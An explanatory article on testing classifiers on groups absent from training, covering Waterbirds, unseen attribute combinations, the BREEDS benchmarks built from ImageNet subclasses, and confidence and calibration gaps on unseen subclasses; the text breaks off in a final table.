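# Testing image and text classifiers on groups absent from training: BREEDS and held-out attribute combinations

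## What it means for a group to be absent from training

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a pair of sentences, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers fit the model to labelled examples (the training data, or source) and then measure its accuracy on new examples (the test data, or target). Usually both sets come from the same pool, so any kind of example in the test data probably also appears in the training data. Some benchmarks deliberately include kinds of test example that the training data lack, such as Dalmatians when every training dog was a poodle or a terrier, or ducks in a forest when every training duck was on water.

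Such gaps also arise unintentionally. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020), the source of the Dalmatian example, also mentions self-driving cars that encounter unexpected weather. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) gives the example of a species classifier for biodiversity monitoring, which keeps encountering newly catalogued species of a genus it already covers. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2025) notes that historical healthcare datasets may lack patients with a particular combination of disease status and demographics, because a study had restrictive inclusion criteria or because clinical practice has since changed.

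### Groups in the Waterbirds dataset

A small dataset called Waterbirds can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as puffins, gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The background is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest).

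The bird type is the class, which the model must predict. The background is an attribute, a labelled property of an example. Some papers count the class as an attribute too, which simplifies the notation. A class together with an attribute value defines a group, so two bird types and two backgrounds give four groups. In the training data, Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of each bird type on its matching background. The resulting counts below are from *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on the same dataset.

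| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Total | 4,795 | 100% |

Text datasets have the same structure. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the class is whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never". That makes six groups, and the smallest, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 of 206,175 training examples.

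The standard training procedure, empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses the model parameters that minimize the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Small groups have little effect on an average. For example, a model that misclassified every waterbird on land would lose only 1.2 points of accuracy on data with the training proportions. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any test group. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds with ERM, its average test accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The network had classified all the training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so its low worst-group accuracy came from poor generalization.

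Measuring worst-group performance requires enough test images in every group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore placed half of each bird type on land and half on water in the test set, unlike in the training set. They could do this because they were making the images themselves. For most datasets, researchers can't produce more examples of a rare group on demand.

### Rare groups and absent groups

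Training and test data can thus contain the same groups in different proportions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, express this by writing each distribution as a mixture. For the four groups of Waterbirds:

source = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + α₃P₃ + α₄P₄

target = β₁P₁ + β₂P₂ + β₃P₃ + β₄P₄

Here P₁ is the distribution of images within the first group, α₁ is that group's share of the training data and β₁ is its share of the test data. Drawing an example means picking a group with probability equal to its share, then picking an image from that group. In the order of the table, the α values are 0.730, 0.038, 0.012 and 0.220. Average accuracy on the test data is the sum of the group accuracies weighted by the β values, so for any mixture of the groups tested, it is at least the accuracy on the worst group.

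The support of a distribution is the set of groups with a share above zero. A rare group has a small but nonzero α, so it is in the support of the source. An absent group has α = 0 and β > 0, so it is in the support of the target but not the source. Waterbirds as published has two rare groups and no absent groups.

Absence is the extreme case of rarity when measured by proportion, but unlike with a rare group, the training loss provides no evidence about how a model treats an absent one. Some of the literature classes the two together. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, define an unseen attribute value as a special case of "low-data drift", their name for rare values, and Su and colleagues call absent subclasses the extreme case of under-represented ones. The average training loss is a sum of the groups' losses, each multiplied by its α,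 and at α = 0 the group's term disappears. If waterbirds on land are absent, two models that differ only in how they treat them have exactly the same training loss, and no reweighting of the remaining examples changes that.

The mixture notation assumes that only the proportions change between source and target. The P's stay the same, so a waterbird on land looks the same in both. Ying and colleagues defend this assumption with an example of two hospitals. They argue that, given the disease and the patient's demographic group, imaging features should have the same distribution at both sites, and that the sites differ mainly in which patients they see. But hospitals also differ in equipment, which Wiles and colleagues cite as a cause of shift because it changes the staining on cell images. Their framework treats the hospital itself as an attribute. The assumption therefore depends on the list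 of attributes including every one that affects the images. A researcher can at least compare the few training images of a rare group with the test images, but an absent group has no training images to compare.

### New values and new combinations

Dalmatians and forest ducks are both absent groups, but they are absent in different ways.

The model has to predict a superclass, a broad category such as "dog". The finer kinds within a superclass are its subclasses, and Dalmatians are an unseen subclass. Formally, Su and colleagues assign each subclass to a single superclass and split the subclasses into a seen set S, which supplies all the training data, and an unseen set U. They require every superclass to have at least one subclass in each set. The model therefore trains on examples of every superclass, and the test includes new subclasses of each.

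Values of an attribute that is independent of the class can also be absent from training. Wiles and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies objects by shape and is tested on a colour missing from its training data. For an attribute a and a value v, their condition is p_train(a = v) = 0 and p_test(a = v) > 0. They also require training to contain more than one other value of the attribute. Training on both red and blue circles gives a model some basis for learning that colour does not matter to shape, which training on red circles alone does not. An unseen subclass, unlike an unseen colour, belongs to only one class, but both are values that never occur in training.

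The forest ducks are an unseen combination, because training contains waterbirds and land backgrounds but never the two together. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, state the condition in terms of sets. They describe each example by its list of attribute values, including the class, such as (waterbird, land). Z_train is the set of combinations that occur in training, Z_test is the set that occur in the test, and Z× is the set of all possible combinations of the values seen in training. The test involves unseen combinations when Z_test is not contained in Z_train but is contained in Z×. On Waterbirds, they delete the 56 waterbirds on land from training. The other three groups still supply both bird types and both backgrounds, so Z× has all four combinations while Z_train has three. Ying and colleagues study the same structure with a different group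 missing. Their training data has no waterbirds on water, and every waterbird in it is in a forest.

The requirement that Z_test lie within Z× distinguishes unseen combinations of known attribute values from values that never appeared in training. If subclass is the attribute, "Dalmatian" is not a value seen in training, so it lies outside Z×, and a guarantee about recombining known values does not apply to it.

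The training data are also uninformative in different ways. With waterbirds on land removed, the share of waterbirds among training images with a land background is exactly zero, which is wrong for the test. As Mahajan and colleagues point out, a classifier that reproduces the training distribution perfectly will therefore give the combination a probability of zero. If the test images instead have a desert background, which no training image has, the corresponding share is undefined (zero divided by zero). The training data contain no regularity about deserts, not even a misleading one, so the model's predictions there depend on how it happens to extend what it learned from other backgrounds.

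Whether an absent group counts as an unseen combination of attributes or an unseen subclass depends partly on the labels. If a dataset recorded coat pattern, and its training images included plain dogs and spotted cats, a Dalmatian could count as an unseen combination of "dog" and "spotted". Without such labels, it is just a new subclass. Much of the difficulty with unseen subclasses may arise because the images contain features that a new breed shares with familiar animals, but those features are not labeled.

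### Where absence sits among other shifts

Yang and colleagues sort differences in group proportions into four basic types. They divide an input into core features, which identify the class, and attributes, which do not. The probability that a model should assign to a class then splits into three factors: one for the core features, one for how strongly the attributes go with the class, and one for how common the class is. They assume that the first factor stays fixed, and the four types are distortions of the other two.

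| Type of shift | What is true of training but not of the test | On Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute value is much likelier with one class than in general | 95% of waterbirds are on water |
| Attribute imbalance | One attribute value is much commoner than another | 3,554 images show land, 1,241 water |
| Class imbalance | One class is much commoner than another | 3,682 landbirds, 1,113 waterbirds |
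| Attribute generalization | An attribute value has probability zero given the class | Does not occur |

Real datasets usually mix several types, and Waterbirds has the first three at once. Absent groups belong to the fourth, attribute generalization. An attribute value is new if its probability in training is zero for every class; if the probability is zero for one class and positive for another, only the combination is new. The formula covers both cases, and so do the three datasets that Yang and colleagues place under this type. NICO++ has 60 object classes in six contexts, such as grass, rock and water. They removed every pairing of class and context with fewer than 75 images from its training data, which leaves those combinations unseen. Living17, one of the BREEDS benchmarks, tests unseen subclasses, though they remark that an "attribute" is hard to define there. ImageNetBG tests familiar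 objects on backgrounds that did not occur in training.

ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.8% on ImageNetBG, 35.0% on NICO++ and 27.7% on Living17. The three tests differ in more than the kind of absence, so these figures don't show which kind is harder. The Living17 network was trained from scratch, while the other two were pretrained. On NICO++ the figure is the minimum over hundreds of groups with 50 test images each, while on the other two, which have no attribute labels, it is the accuracy on the worst class. Still, the spread suggests that we can learn little about either kind of absence from an average over the three, which is how Yang and colleagues summarize the type.

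Other classifications group these cases differently. Wiles and colleagues distinguish three types of shift: spurious correlation, low-data drift and unseen data shift. Unseen data shift covers only new attribute values, and unseen combinations fall under spurious correlation. For example, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes training data made up of red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, and treats this as a correlation between shape and colour. Because the data contain no counterexamples to this correlation, six of the nine possible combinations are unseen.

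Papers use the term "subpopulation shift" in two ways. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets, uses it when training and test data contain the same domains in different proportions, and uses "domain generalization" when the domains are disjoint. Santurkar and colleagues use "subpopulation shift" for their BREEDS benchmarks, in which the training and test subclasses are disjoint. If two papers report results on subpopulation shift, one may therefore have studied a group that is rare in training and the other a group that is absent from it.

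Testing on an absent group differs from two related problems, zero-shot learning and out-of-distribution detection. In zero-shot learning, the model must predict a class for which it has no labelled examples, and it typically relies on side information such as a written description of the class. When only a group is absent, the model has already seen the class in training and needs no description of it. Out-of-distribution detection concerns inputs that have no valid label, such as a photograph of a truck given to a bird classifier, and the right response is to flag them. A Dalmatian should still be labelled "dog" even if training included no Dalmatians, so a detector that rejects the image as unfamiliar prevents the model from giving an answer that might have been correct.

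## How BREEDS builds tests from unseen ImageNet subclasses

A test on unseen subclasses needs two labels for every image: a superclass to predict, and a subclass that determines whether the image is used for training or testing. Most datasets have only one label per image, and adding finer labels by hand is slow. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, already has very fine classes, such as the dog breeds Great Pyrenees and papillon, so Santurkar and colleagues used these classes as subclasses and grouped similar ones into superclasses.

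### Earlier tests on withheld subclasses

Researchers had withheld subclasses before BREEDS. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, called accuracy on unseen subclasses "subtype robustness". One of their tests used CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny images with 20 broad classes and five subclasses in each. They withheld one to four subclasses from every broad class, trained a network on the rest to predict the broad class, and averaged the results. The network's error rate was 13.2% on subclasses it had trained on and 59.7% on the withheld ones.

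A similar test used 10,000 icons from technology companies, sorted into 50 classes. Three networks trained without 50 kinds of icon, such as the ducks in the "bird" class, classified between 57.5% and 60.0% of the withheld icons correctly. When the training data instead lacked one version of an icon but included its other versions, accuracy was at least 97%, so a shortage of training data can't explain the low accuracy on withheld kinds.

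The later version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), has a larger test in an appendix. They chose 25 broad types, such as bird, fungus and vehicle, from the full ImageNet, which has about 22,000 classes. A subclass counted as seen if it was also in ImageNet-1K, the thousand-class subset on which most image classifiers train, and as unseen otherwise. They took classifiers already trained on ImageNet-1K and refitted the last layer to predict the 25 types from seen subclasses. Accuracy was clearly lower on the unseen subclasses. Newer architectures did better on both, but stayed close to the trend linking unseen accuracy to ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

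Santurkar and colleagues credit this appendix as a precursor, but note that it had only one task, made by hand, and that the extra ImageNet classes were no longer publicly available by 2020. Another weakness is that the appendix chose its unseen subclasses by whether they belonged to ImageNet-1K, so they may already have been harder or more obscure than the seen ones. BREEDS takes both sets from ImageNet-1K and assigns subclasses to them at random.

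### Repairing the WordNet hierarchy

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, with specific terms below more general ones. Santurkar and colleagues found that the general terms make poor superclasses for images, because WordNet is a hierarchy of word meanings, not of objects.

Some of WordNet's general terms are too abstract to have a typical appearance. An umbrella and a roof are both "coverings", but learning to recognize umbrellas gives a model little basis for putting a roof in the same class. A term's depth in the hierarchy is also an unreliable guide to how specific it is. The part of WordNet below "dog" is 25 times as large as the part below "cat", so two terms at the same distance from the top can differ greatly in breadth. A term can also have several parents, so one image could belong to two superclasses and have two correct answers.

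Santurkar and colleagues list examples of superclasses that another group made in 2016 by clustering WordNet automatically. "Organism" contains flamingos, stingrays and golden retrievers, while "produce" contains only fruit and vegetables. "Covering" includes window shades, pajamas and football helmets, and it shares 49 ImageNet classes with "commodity". In a test built on these superclasses, an unseen kind of organism would be a far bigger change than an unseen kind of produce.

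They therefore edited the hierarchy by hand, following two rules. Classes should be grouped by what they look like, not by function, and nodes of similar specificity should be at the same depth. Four operations were enough:

| Operation | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Collapse a node, connecting its children directly to its parents | Removes redundant or overly specific levels |
| Insert a dummy node above a node | Pushes the node down to the depth of comparable ones |
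| Delete a node and all its edges | Removes abstract terms such as "covering" |
| Add an edge from a node to a parent | Gives the children of deleted nodes a new place |

For instance, they used these operations to put "dog" at the same level as "cat" and "flower". They also dropped some ImageNet classes that did not fit anywhere. Every node in the edited hierarchy has exactly one parent, so each image has exactly one superclass at any given depth.

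The result still depends on their judgment, and some groupings by function remain. In one published task, the superclass "timepiece" has digital watches and stopwatches in the training set and digital clocks and parking meters in the test set. In another, "footwear" includes knee pads and Christmas stockings. A model that fails on these subclasses may still have learned what shoes and watches look like.

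### From the hierarchy to a benchmark

Once the hierarchy exists, a short program can generate any number of tasks from it. The user chooses a depth, an even number of subclasses per superclass, and optionally a part of the hierarchy, such as living things. The program then goes through these steps:

1. It takes every node at the chosen depth as a superclass, and skips those with too few ImageNet classes below them.
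2. It draws the chosen number of ImageNet classes at random from each superclass, so that all superclasses have equally many.
3. It assigns half of the drawn classes to the source and the other half to the target.
4. It gives every image the label of its superclass.

BREEDS keeps ImageNet's split between training and validation images within each subclass. The model trains on the training images of the source subclasses. Source accuracy is its accuracy on the validation images of those subclasses, which measures ordinary generalization to new photographs of familiar subclasses. Target accuracy is its accuracy on the validation images of the target subclasses.

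For the task Living-17, for example, the program worked at depth five among living things and drew four classes for each superclass. For "dog", it drew the bloodhound, the Pekinese, the Great Pyrenees and the papillon from the many breeds in ImageNet, and assigned the first two to the source. A model therefore trains on bloodhounds and Pekinese, all labelled "dog", together with 16 other superclasses, including "wolf" (coyotes and red wolves) and "fox" (grey and Arctic foxes). In the test, it must label Great Pyrenees and papillons "dog" rather than "wolf" or "fox", but it doesn't have to name the breed.

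At shallower depths, dogs belong to broader superclasses. In Entity-30 they fall under "carnivore", whose source half is three dog breeds and a ferret, and whose target half happens to be four more dog breeds. In Entity-13 they fall under "mammal". Its source half has three dog breeds, three cats (one of them a tiger), an ibex, a hippopotamus, a dugong and a colobus monkey. Its target half has six more dog breeds, a llama, a lesser panda, an armadillo and an indri, which is a kind of lemur. Some of the target subclasses, such as pugs, are therefore similar to ones the model trained on, while others, such as armadillos, are not.

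Santurkar and colleagues published four tasks, each named after the part of the hierarchy it covers and its number of superclasses.

| Task | Part of the hierarchy | Depth | Superclasses | Subclasses in each (source + target) | Subclasses in total | Example superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | All | 3 | 13 | 10 + 10 | 260 | Mammal, furniture |
| Entity-30 | All | 4 | 30 | 4 + 4 | 240 | Carnivore, fruit |
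| Living-17 | Living things | 5 | 17 | 2 + 2 | 68 | Dog, bear |
| Nonliving-26 | Non-living things | 5 | 26 | 2 + 2 | 104 | Fence, ball |

The split into source and target subclasses need not be random. In an appendix, BREEDS also tests easier splits, in which source and target subclasses share a parent in the hierarchy, and harder ones, in which the two sets are further apart. For dogs, an easier split would put some terriers on each side, and a harder one would put all the terriers on one side. On Entity-13 and Entity-30, source accuracy was about the same across splits, but target accuracy varied considerably and was lowest on the harder ones. A BREEDS result therefore depends on the split as well as the model, and results from different splits are not comparable.

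The BREEDS code is in a public library called robustness. Its guide, *Creating BREEDS subpopulation shift benchmarks*, explains how to set the depth, the number of subclasses and the type of split ("rand", "good" or "bad"), and how to load the four published tasks. The guide's sample code creates the target dataset but then mistakenly builds the target data loaders from the source dataset. Anyone who copies it will measure source accuracy twice, and the model will appear to lose no accuracy on unseen subclasses.

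The method needs only a sensible grouping of a dataset's classes. Santurkar and colleagues name several other image datasets that have one, including CIFAR-100 and Open Images. They note that if a dataset has no such grouping, the work of making one grows with the number of classes, not the number of images. They also suggest splitting data by other recorded properties, such as the brand in product reviews or the location in driving footage, which would test classifiers on new attribute values rather than unseen subclasses.

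### The human baseline

A drop in accuracy on the target would mean little if the superclasses were arbitrary, because no model could be expected to generalize from bloodhounds and Pekinese to papillons if they shared no visible features. Santurkar and colleagues therefore tested whether people could generalize in this way.

The researchers recruited annotators on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each annotator saw two groups of 20 images, from the source halves of two random superclasses, and then sorted 12 new images into the two groups. The new images came from the target halves in the main condition and from the source halves in a control condition. The researchers paired every superclass with three others and gave each task to three annotators, paying $0.15 per task.

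Annotators saw the groups without names, so that they would rely on the images alone and not on what they knew about, say, dogs. They saw only two superclasses at a time, which made it manageable to work out the categories from examples.

Annotators did well on new source images and only slightly worse on target images. They did better on BREEDS superclasses than on the automatically clustered WordNet ones, even when no subclasses were unseen, which suggests that the hand editing made the categories more visually coherent.

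This is good evidence that the superclasses make sense to people. It is weaker evidence about how people generalize, because annotators can use what they already know even when the class names are hidden. Most people will recognize a group of bloodhounds and Pekinese as dogs and will have seen small long-haired dogs before, so the papillon is not an unseen subclass for them as it is for the model. Random pairs of superclasses are also often easy to tell apart, and guessing is right half the time, so the study doesn't measure how much accuracy people would lose if they had to choose among all 17 or 30 superclasses.

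To compare models with the annotators, the researchers gave their best network, DenseNet-121, the same two-way choice and counted the superclass it assigned the higher probability as its answer. The network was far more accurate than the annotators on source images but less accurate on target images. A general weakness at recognizing objects therefore can't explain why it fell behind. But unlike the annotators, the network had learned about dogs only from the source images.

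### Accuracy of the 2020 models

Santurkar and colleagues trained six networks with ERM on each task, from AlexNet, a design from 2012, to DenseNet-121. They trained all of them from scratch, and this matters because a network pretrained on ImageNet-1K would already have seen the target subclasses. In most cases accuracy fell by more than 30 points between source and target. Their appendix has exact figures for some of the networks. Those for ResNet-50, a widely used image network with 50 layers, are typical:

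| Task | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Drop (points) | Target accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 29.1 | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 38.1 | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 34.2 | 86.0% |
| Nonliving-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 46.3 | 76.6% |

The drops are large, but the networks still applied some of what they had learned to the new subclasses. On Nonliving-26, ResNet-50 was right 42% of the time, while random guessing among the 26 superclasses would be right about 4% of the time. These figures are old, but in 2026 Su and colleagues retrained networks, including newer architectures, on Living-17 and Nonliving-26 and still found drops of about 30 to 40 points.

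Networks with higher source accuracy also kept a larger fraction of it on the target. Santurkar and colleagues calculated what each network's target accuracy would be if it lost the same fraction of its source accuracy as AlexNet did, and the better networks exceeded that prediction. So ordinary progress in image classification, at least up to 2020, also helped somewhat with unseen subclasses. But the pattern depends on the wide range of networks, from AlexNet to DenseNet-121. Among the three ResNets with exact figures in the appendix, the fraction kept on Living-17 varies only from 63.0% to 64.4%, and the 95% confidence interval on target accuracy alone is more than two points either way.

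#### Retraining the last layer

The last column of the table comes from an experiment on where the errors arise. These networks convert an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer computes each superclass's score as a weighted sum of them. A model could fail on papillons because its features do not capture what papillons have in common with other dogs, or because the features are adequate but the last layer, fitted only to bloodhounds and Pekinese, gives them the wrong weights.

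To distinguish these, the researchers kept the features fixed and retrained only the last layer on training images of the target subclasses. For ResNet-50, this recovered between 58% (on Entity-13) and 81% (on Living-17) of the lost accuracy. Much of the problem is therefore in the last layer. The features already separate the unseen subclasses fairly well, even though they were learned without images of those subclasses. Networks trained entirely on the target subclasses were still more accurate, so the features are not fully adequate. On the harder splits, retraining the last layer brought target accuracy to about the same level as on the easier ones, so a better last layer could also avoid most of the extra errors there.

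The retrained figures are somewhat optimistic, since the researchers picked the best of 13 learning rates by accuracy on the test images. More importantly, they no longer measure performance on an absent group, because refitting the layer takes labelled images of papillons, and anyone who has those could add them to the training data. The experiment shows where the errors arise, but not how to avoid them when the group really is absent.

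### Training methods meant to improve robustness

By 2020 there were several training methods that made networks less sensitive to noise and other changes in an image. Each discourages a network from relying on certain features, so it was plausible that they might also help with unseen subclasses. Santurkar and colleagues tried these:

- *Adversarial training* changes each training image slightly, in whatever direction most increases the loss, so that the network learns to withstand such changes. A parameter ε limits the size of the change.
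- *Stylized training* uses versions of the images with altered textures, which encourages the network to rely on shape.
- *Gaussian noise* adds random variation to every pixel.
- *Random erasing*, which they call "erase noise", blanks out a random rectangle in half of the images.

These methods can reduce source accuracy too, which makes target accuracy hard to interpret alone. The researchers therefore compared relative accuracy, which is target accuracy divided by source accuracy. For example, a ResNet-18 with standard training had 92.0% source accuracy and 58.2% target accuracy on Living-17, so its relative accuracy was 63.3%. The following relative accuracies for ResNet-18 are calculated from the source and target accuracies in their appendix.

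| Training method | Entity-13 | Entity-30 | Living-17 | Nonliving-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.7% | 56.9% | 63.3% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial (ε = 0.5) | 68.5% | 57.1% | 61.7% | 47.5% |
| Random erasing | 69.0% | 56.7% | 64.0% | 48.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 62.2% | 48.3% | 57.6% | 45.0% |
| Stylized | 65.3% | 53.1% | 55.5% | 42.8% |

Santurkar and colleagues describe the benefits of adversarial training and random erasing as small but non-trivial, though most of the gains could be due to chance. The largest gain for any network and task in the appendix is 1.9 points, for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Entity-13, while the confidence intervals on target accuracy for standard training are 1.1 to 2.4 points either way. On Living-17, adversarial training lowered relative accuracy for both networks tested.

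Gaussian noise and stylized training reduced ResNet-18's source accuracy by 10 to 17 points and also lowered its relative accuracy. When the researchers refitted the last layer, target accuracy was still lower with stylized training. They take this as a sign that texture is useful for these tasks. That is plausible for fur and scales, but the networks were also trained on altered photographs and tested on ordinary ones, and this mismatch could account for part of the loss.

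Adversarial training had a somewhat clearer effect on the features. A ResNet-50 trained this way with ε = 0.5 reached 87.2% on the Living-17 target after its last layer was retrained, compared with 86.0% for standard training, and it also did better on the other three tasks. But adversarial training made the smaller ResNet-18 do worse on all four, so the benefit may depend on network size.

Relative accuracy can be misleading, because a model can score higher on it by being less accurate on the source. On Entity-13, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 has a higher relative accuracy than the standard one only because its source accuracy is lower. Its target accuracy is also slightly lower (61.1% against 61.5%). Even a model that guesses at random has a relative accuracy of 100%, since it is equally inaccurate on source and target. Santurkar and colleagues therefore plotted relative accuracy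 against source accuracy and looked for methods that improved one without reducing the other.

### Comparing results across splits and tasks

The main strength of the design is that source and target images come from the same dataset. If researchers trained a model on ImageNet dogs and tested it on dog photographs from another collection, its accuracy might fall because of the breeds, but also because of different cameras, cropping or labelling rules. In BREEDS, those other factors are nearly the same for source and target. The superclasses are also the same, so the classification task doesn't change. BREEDS assigns subclasses to source and target at random, so neither should be systematically harder.

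Even with random assignment, the distance between source and target varies across superclasses. In Living-17, a model trained on coyotes and red wolves has to recognize white wolves and timber wolves. In Nonliving-26, one trained on palaces and monasteries has to recognize mobile homes and yurts as "dwellings". The "fruit" superclass in Entity-30 has strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples in the source, and buckeyes, acorns, corn and ears of corn in the target. Each published task uses a single random draw, which can easily be lopsided with only two or four subclasses on each side.

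Source accuracy was fairly even across superclasses, but the drop in accuracy on the target varied widely. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that some superclasses may be broader than others, or that models may be more sensitive to new subclasses in some of them. Telling these explanations apart would require a measure, not based on a model, of how far the new subclasses are from the old ones. Counting steps in the hierarchy measures this only crudely, because the researchers adjusted the depths by hand. Su and colleagues note that among the datasets they used, only iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, supplies such a measure, because biologists have classified each species by genus, family and order.

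Comparisons between the four tasks are harder still to interpret. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 are at the same depth and have two training subclasses per superclass, yet ResNet-50 lost 34 points on Living-17 and 46 on Nonliving-26. Man-made objects of one kind may vary more in appearance than animals of one kind. But Nonliving-26 also has nine more superclasses, so an uncertain prediction has more ways to be wrong.

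Santurkar and colleagues expected broader superclasses to make a task harder, but ResNet-50 lost the least accuracy on Entity-13, which has the broadest superclasses. Entity-13 also has the fewest superclasses to choose from and the most training subclasses in each (ten, compared with four in Entity-30), and either could offset the effect of breadth. Using the two-way test from the human study would equalize the number of possible answers. Separating the effect of breadth from that of training variety would require new tasks that keep the same superclasses and vary only the number of training subclasses.

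## How accuracy and confidence change on unseen subclasses

Su and colleagues found in August 2026 that a classifier's confidence falls much less than its accuracy on unseen subclasses. The BREEDS experiments of 2020 had measured only accuracy. A classifier assigns a probability to every superclass, and its confidence in a prediction is the highest of these. People often use confidence to decide which predictions to accept and which to check by hand, so they could still catch many of the errors on unseen subclasses if confidence fell along with accuracy.

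They trained five networks to predict superclasses: three older designs (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), a transformer (ViT-B/16) and a newer convolutional network (ConvNeXt-T). All five started from random weights, like the networks in the BREEDS experiments.

Two of the five datasets are the BREEDS tasks Living-17 and Nonliving-26. A third, ImageNet-25, follows the older ImageNet test by Hendrycks and Dietterich. The superclasses in iNaturalist-25 are 25 biological orders, and half the species in each order are unseen. CIFAR-100 has such small images that the researchers used only AlexNet and ResNet-18 on it.

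### Three gaps between seen and unseen subclasses

For each network, Su and colleagues measured accuracy, mean confidence and calibration error, first on new images of seen subclasses and then on images of unseen ones. To calculate the calibration error, they sorted the predictions by confidence into 15 bins of equal width and compared accuracy with mean confidence in each bin:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

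Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total. The error is zero if, for example, the network is right on 70% of the predictions that have 70% confidence, and likewise in every other bin. The three gaps are then:

- accuracy gap = accuracy on seen subclasses − accuracy on unseen subclasses
- confidence gap = mean confidence on seen − mean confidence on unseen
- calibration gap = calibration error on unseen − calibration error on seen

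The last subtraction runs the other way because calibration error rises as a model gets worse.

On Living-17, for example, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 56.8%, an accuracy gap of 32.4 points. Its mean confidence fell less, from 93.4% to 84.4%, a confidence gap of 8.9 points (computed before rounding). Its calibration error rose from 4.5 to 27.6 points, a calibration gap of 23.1 points.

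The calibration error on unseen subclasses equals mean confidence minus accuracy (84.4 − 56.8 = 27.6). The two are equal whenever a network is overconfident in every bin, because the differences between confidence and accuracy then all have the same sign. The calibration gap is therefore usually close to the accuracy gap minus the confidence gap, and adds little information to those two.

The table shows the results for ResNet-50, except that the CIFAR-100 row is for ResNet-18.

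| Dataset | Superclasses | Subclasses (seen + unseen) | Accuracy, seen → unseen | Confidence, seen → unseen | Calibration error, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 25 | 383 + 3,872 | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 2.5 → 21.7 |
| Living-17 | 17 | 34 + 34 | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 4.5 → 27.6 |
| Nonliving-26 | 26 | 52 + 52 | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 4.4 → 26.5 |
| iNaturalist-25 | 25 | 3,427 + 3,427 | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 10.3 → 19.3 |
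| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 60 + 40 | 84.7 → 44.8 | 90.9 → 78.5 | 6.2 → 33.8 |

Accuracy fell more than confidence in all 22 combinations of network and dataset. Accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist-25 and by 29 to 40 points on the other datasets, while confidence fell by 2 to 16 points. The calibration gap was between 5 and 28 points.

Newer designs did not reduce the calibration gap. ConvNeXt-T had the highest accuracy on the unseen subclasses of ImageNet-25 (61.3%), but its gap was larger than AlexNet's (21.3 points against 19.3). Su and colleagues write that ViT-B/16 had the largest gap on all three datasets derived from ImageNet, but their results for Nonliving-26 show a slightly larger gap for ConvNeXt-T (24.8 points against 24.5). ViT-B/16 was also the least accurate network on the seen subclasses of both BREEDS tasks. Transformers usually need pretraining on a large dataset, so its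 results may be due more to training from scratch than to the design.

The size of the gap doesn't depend much on how the bins are drawn, changing by at most 0.7 points when each bin held an equal number of predictions. Two scores that need no bins, the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score, were both worse on unseen subclasses in all 22 cases. This is weaker support, because both scores also get worse when a perfectly calibrated model becomes less accurate. Each figure comes from a single training run. A second run from different starting weights gave similar gaps, but it used the same split into seen and unseen subclasses, so it doesn't show how much the gaps depend on the split.

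Confidence also became less useful for picking out errors. Su and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random incorrect one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. On Living-17, the AUROC fell from 0.93 on seen subclasses to 0.75 on unseen ones, while on iNaturalist-25 it fell only from 0.90 to 0.85. A user who accepts only the most confident predictions will therefore accept more errors on unseen subclasses, because there are more errors and more of them have high confidence.

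### Comparison with corrupted images

Earlier research had found that networks also become overconfident on blurred or noisy images. The results so far could therefore just reflect what happens whenever a network loses accuracy. To check, Su and colleagues compared unseen subclasses with image corruptions that lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by the same amount.

They applied 15 standard corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the test images of seen subclasses. For each corruption, they interpolated between the two nearest levels to estimate the severity at which accuracy fell as much as it did on the unseen subclasses, then calculated the drop in confidence at that severity. They excluded any corruption whose five levels all reduced accuracy by more than this amount, or all by less, and averaged the confidence drops for the rest. The clean and corrupted images show the same objects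 and differ only in image quality.

| Dataset | Corruptions included | Drop in confidence, corrupted images | Drop in confidence, unseen subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 14 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
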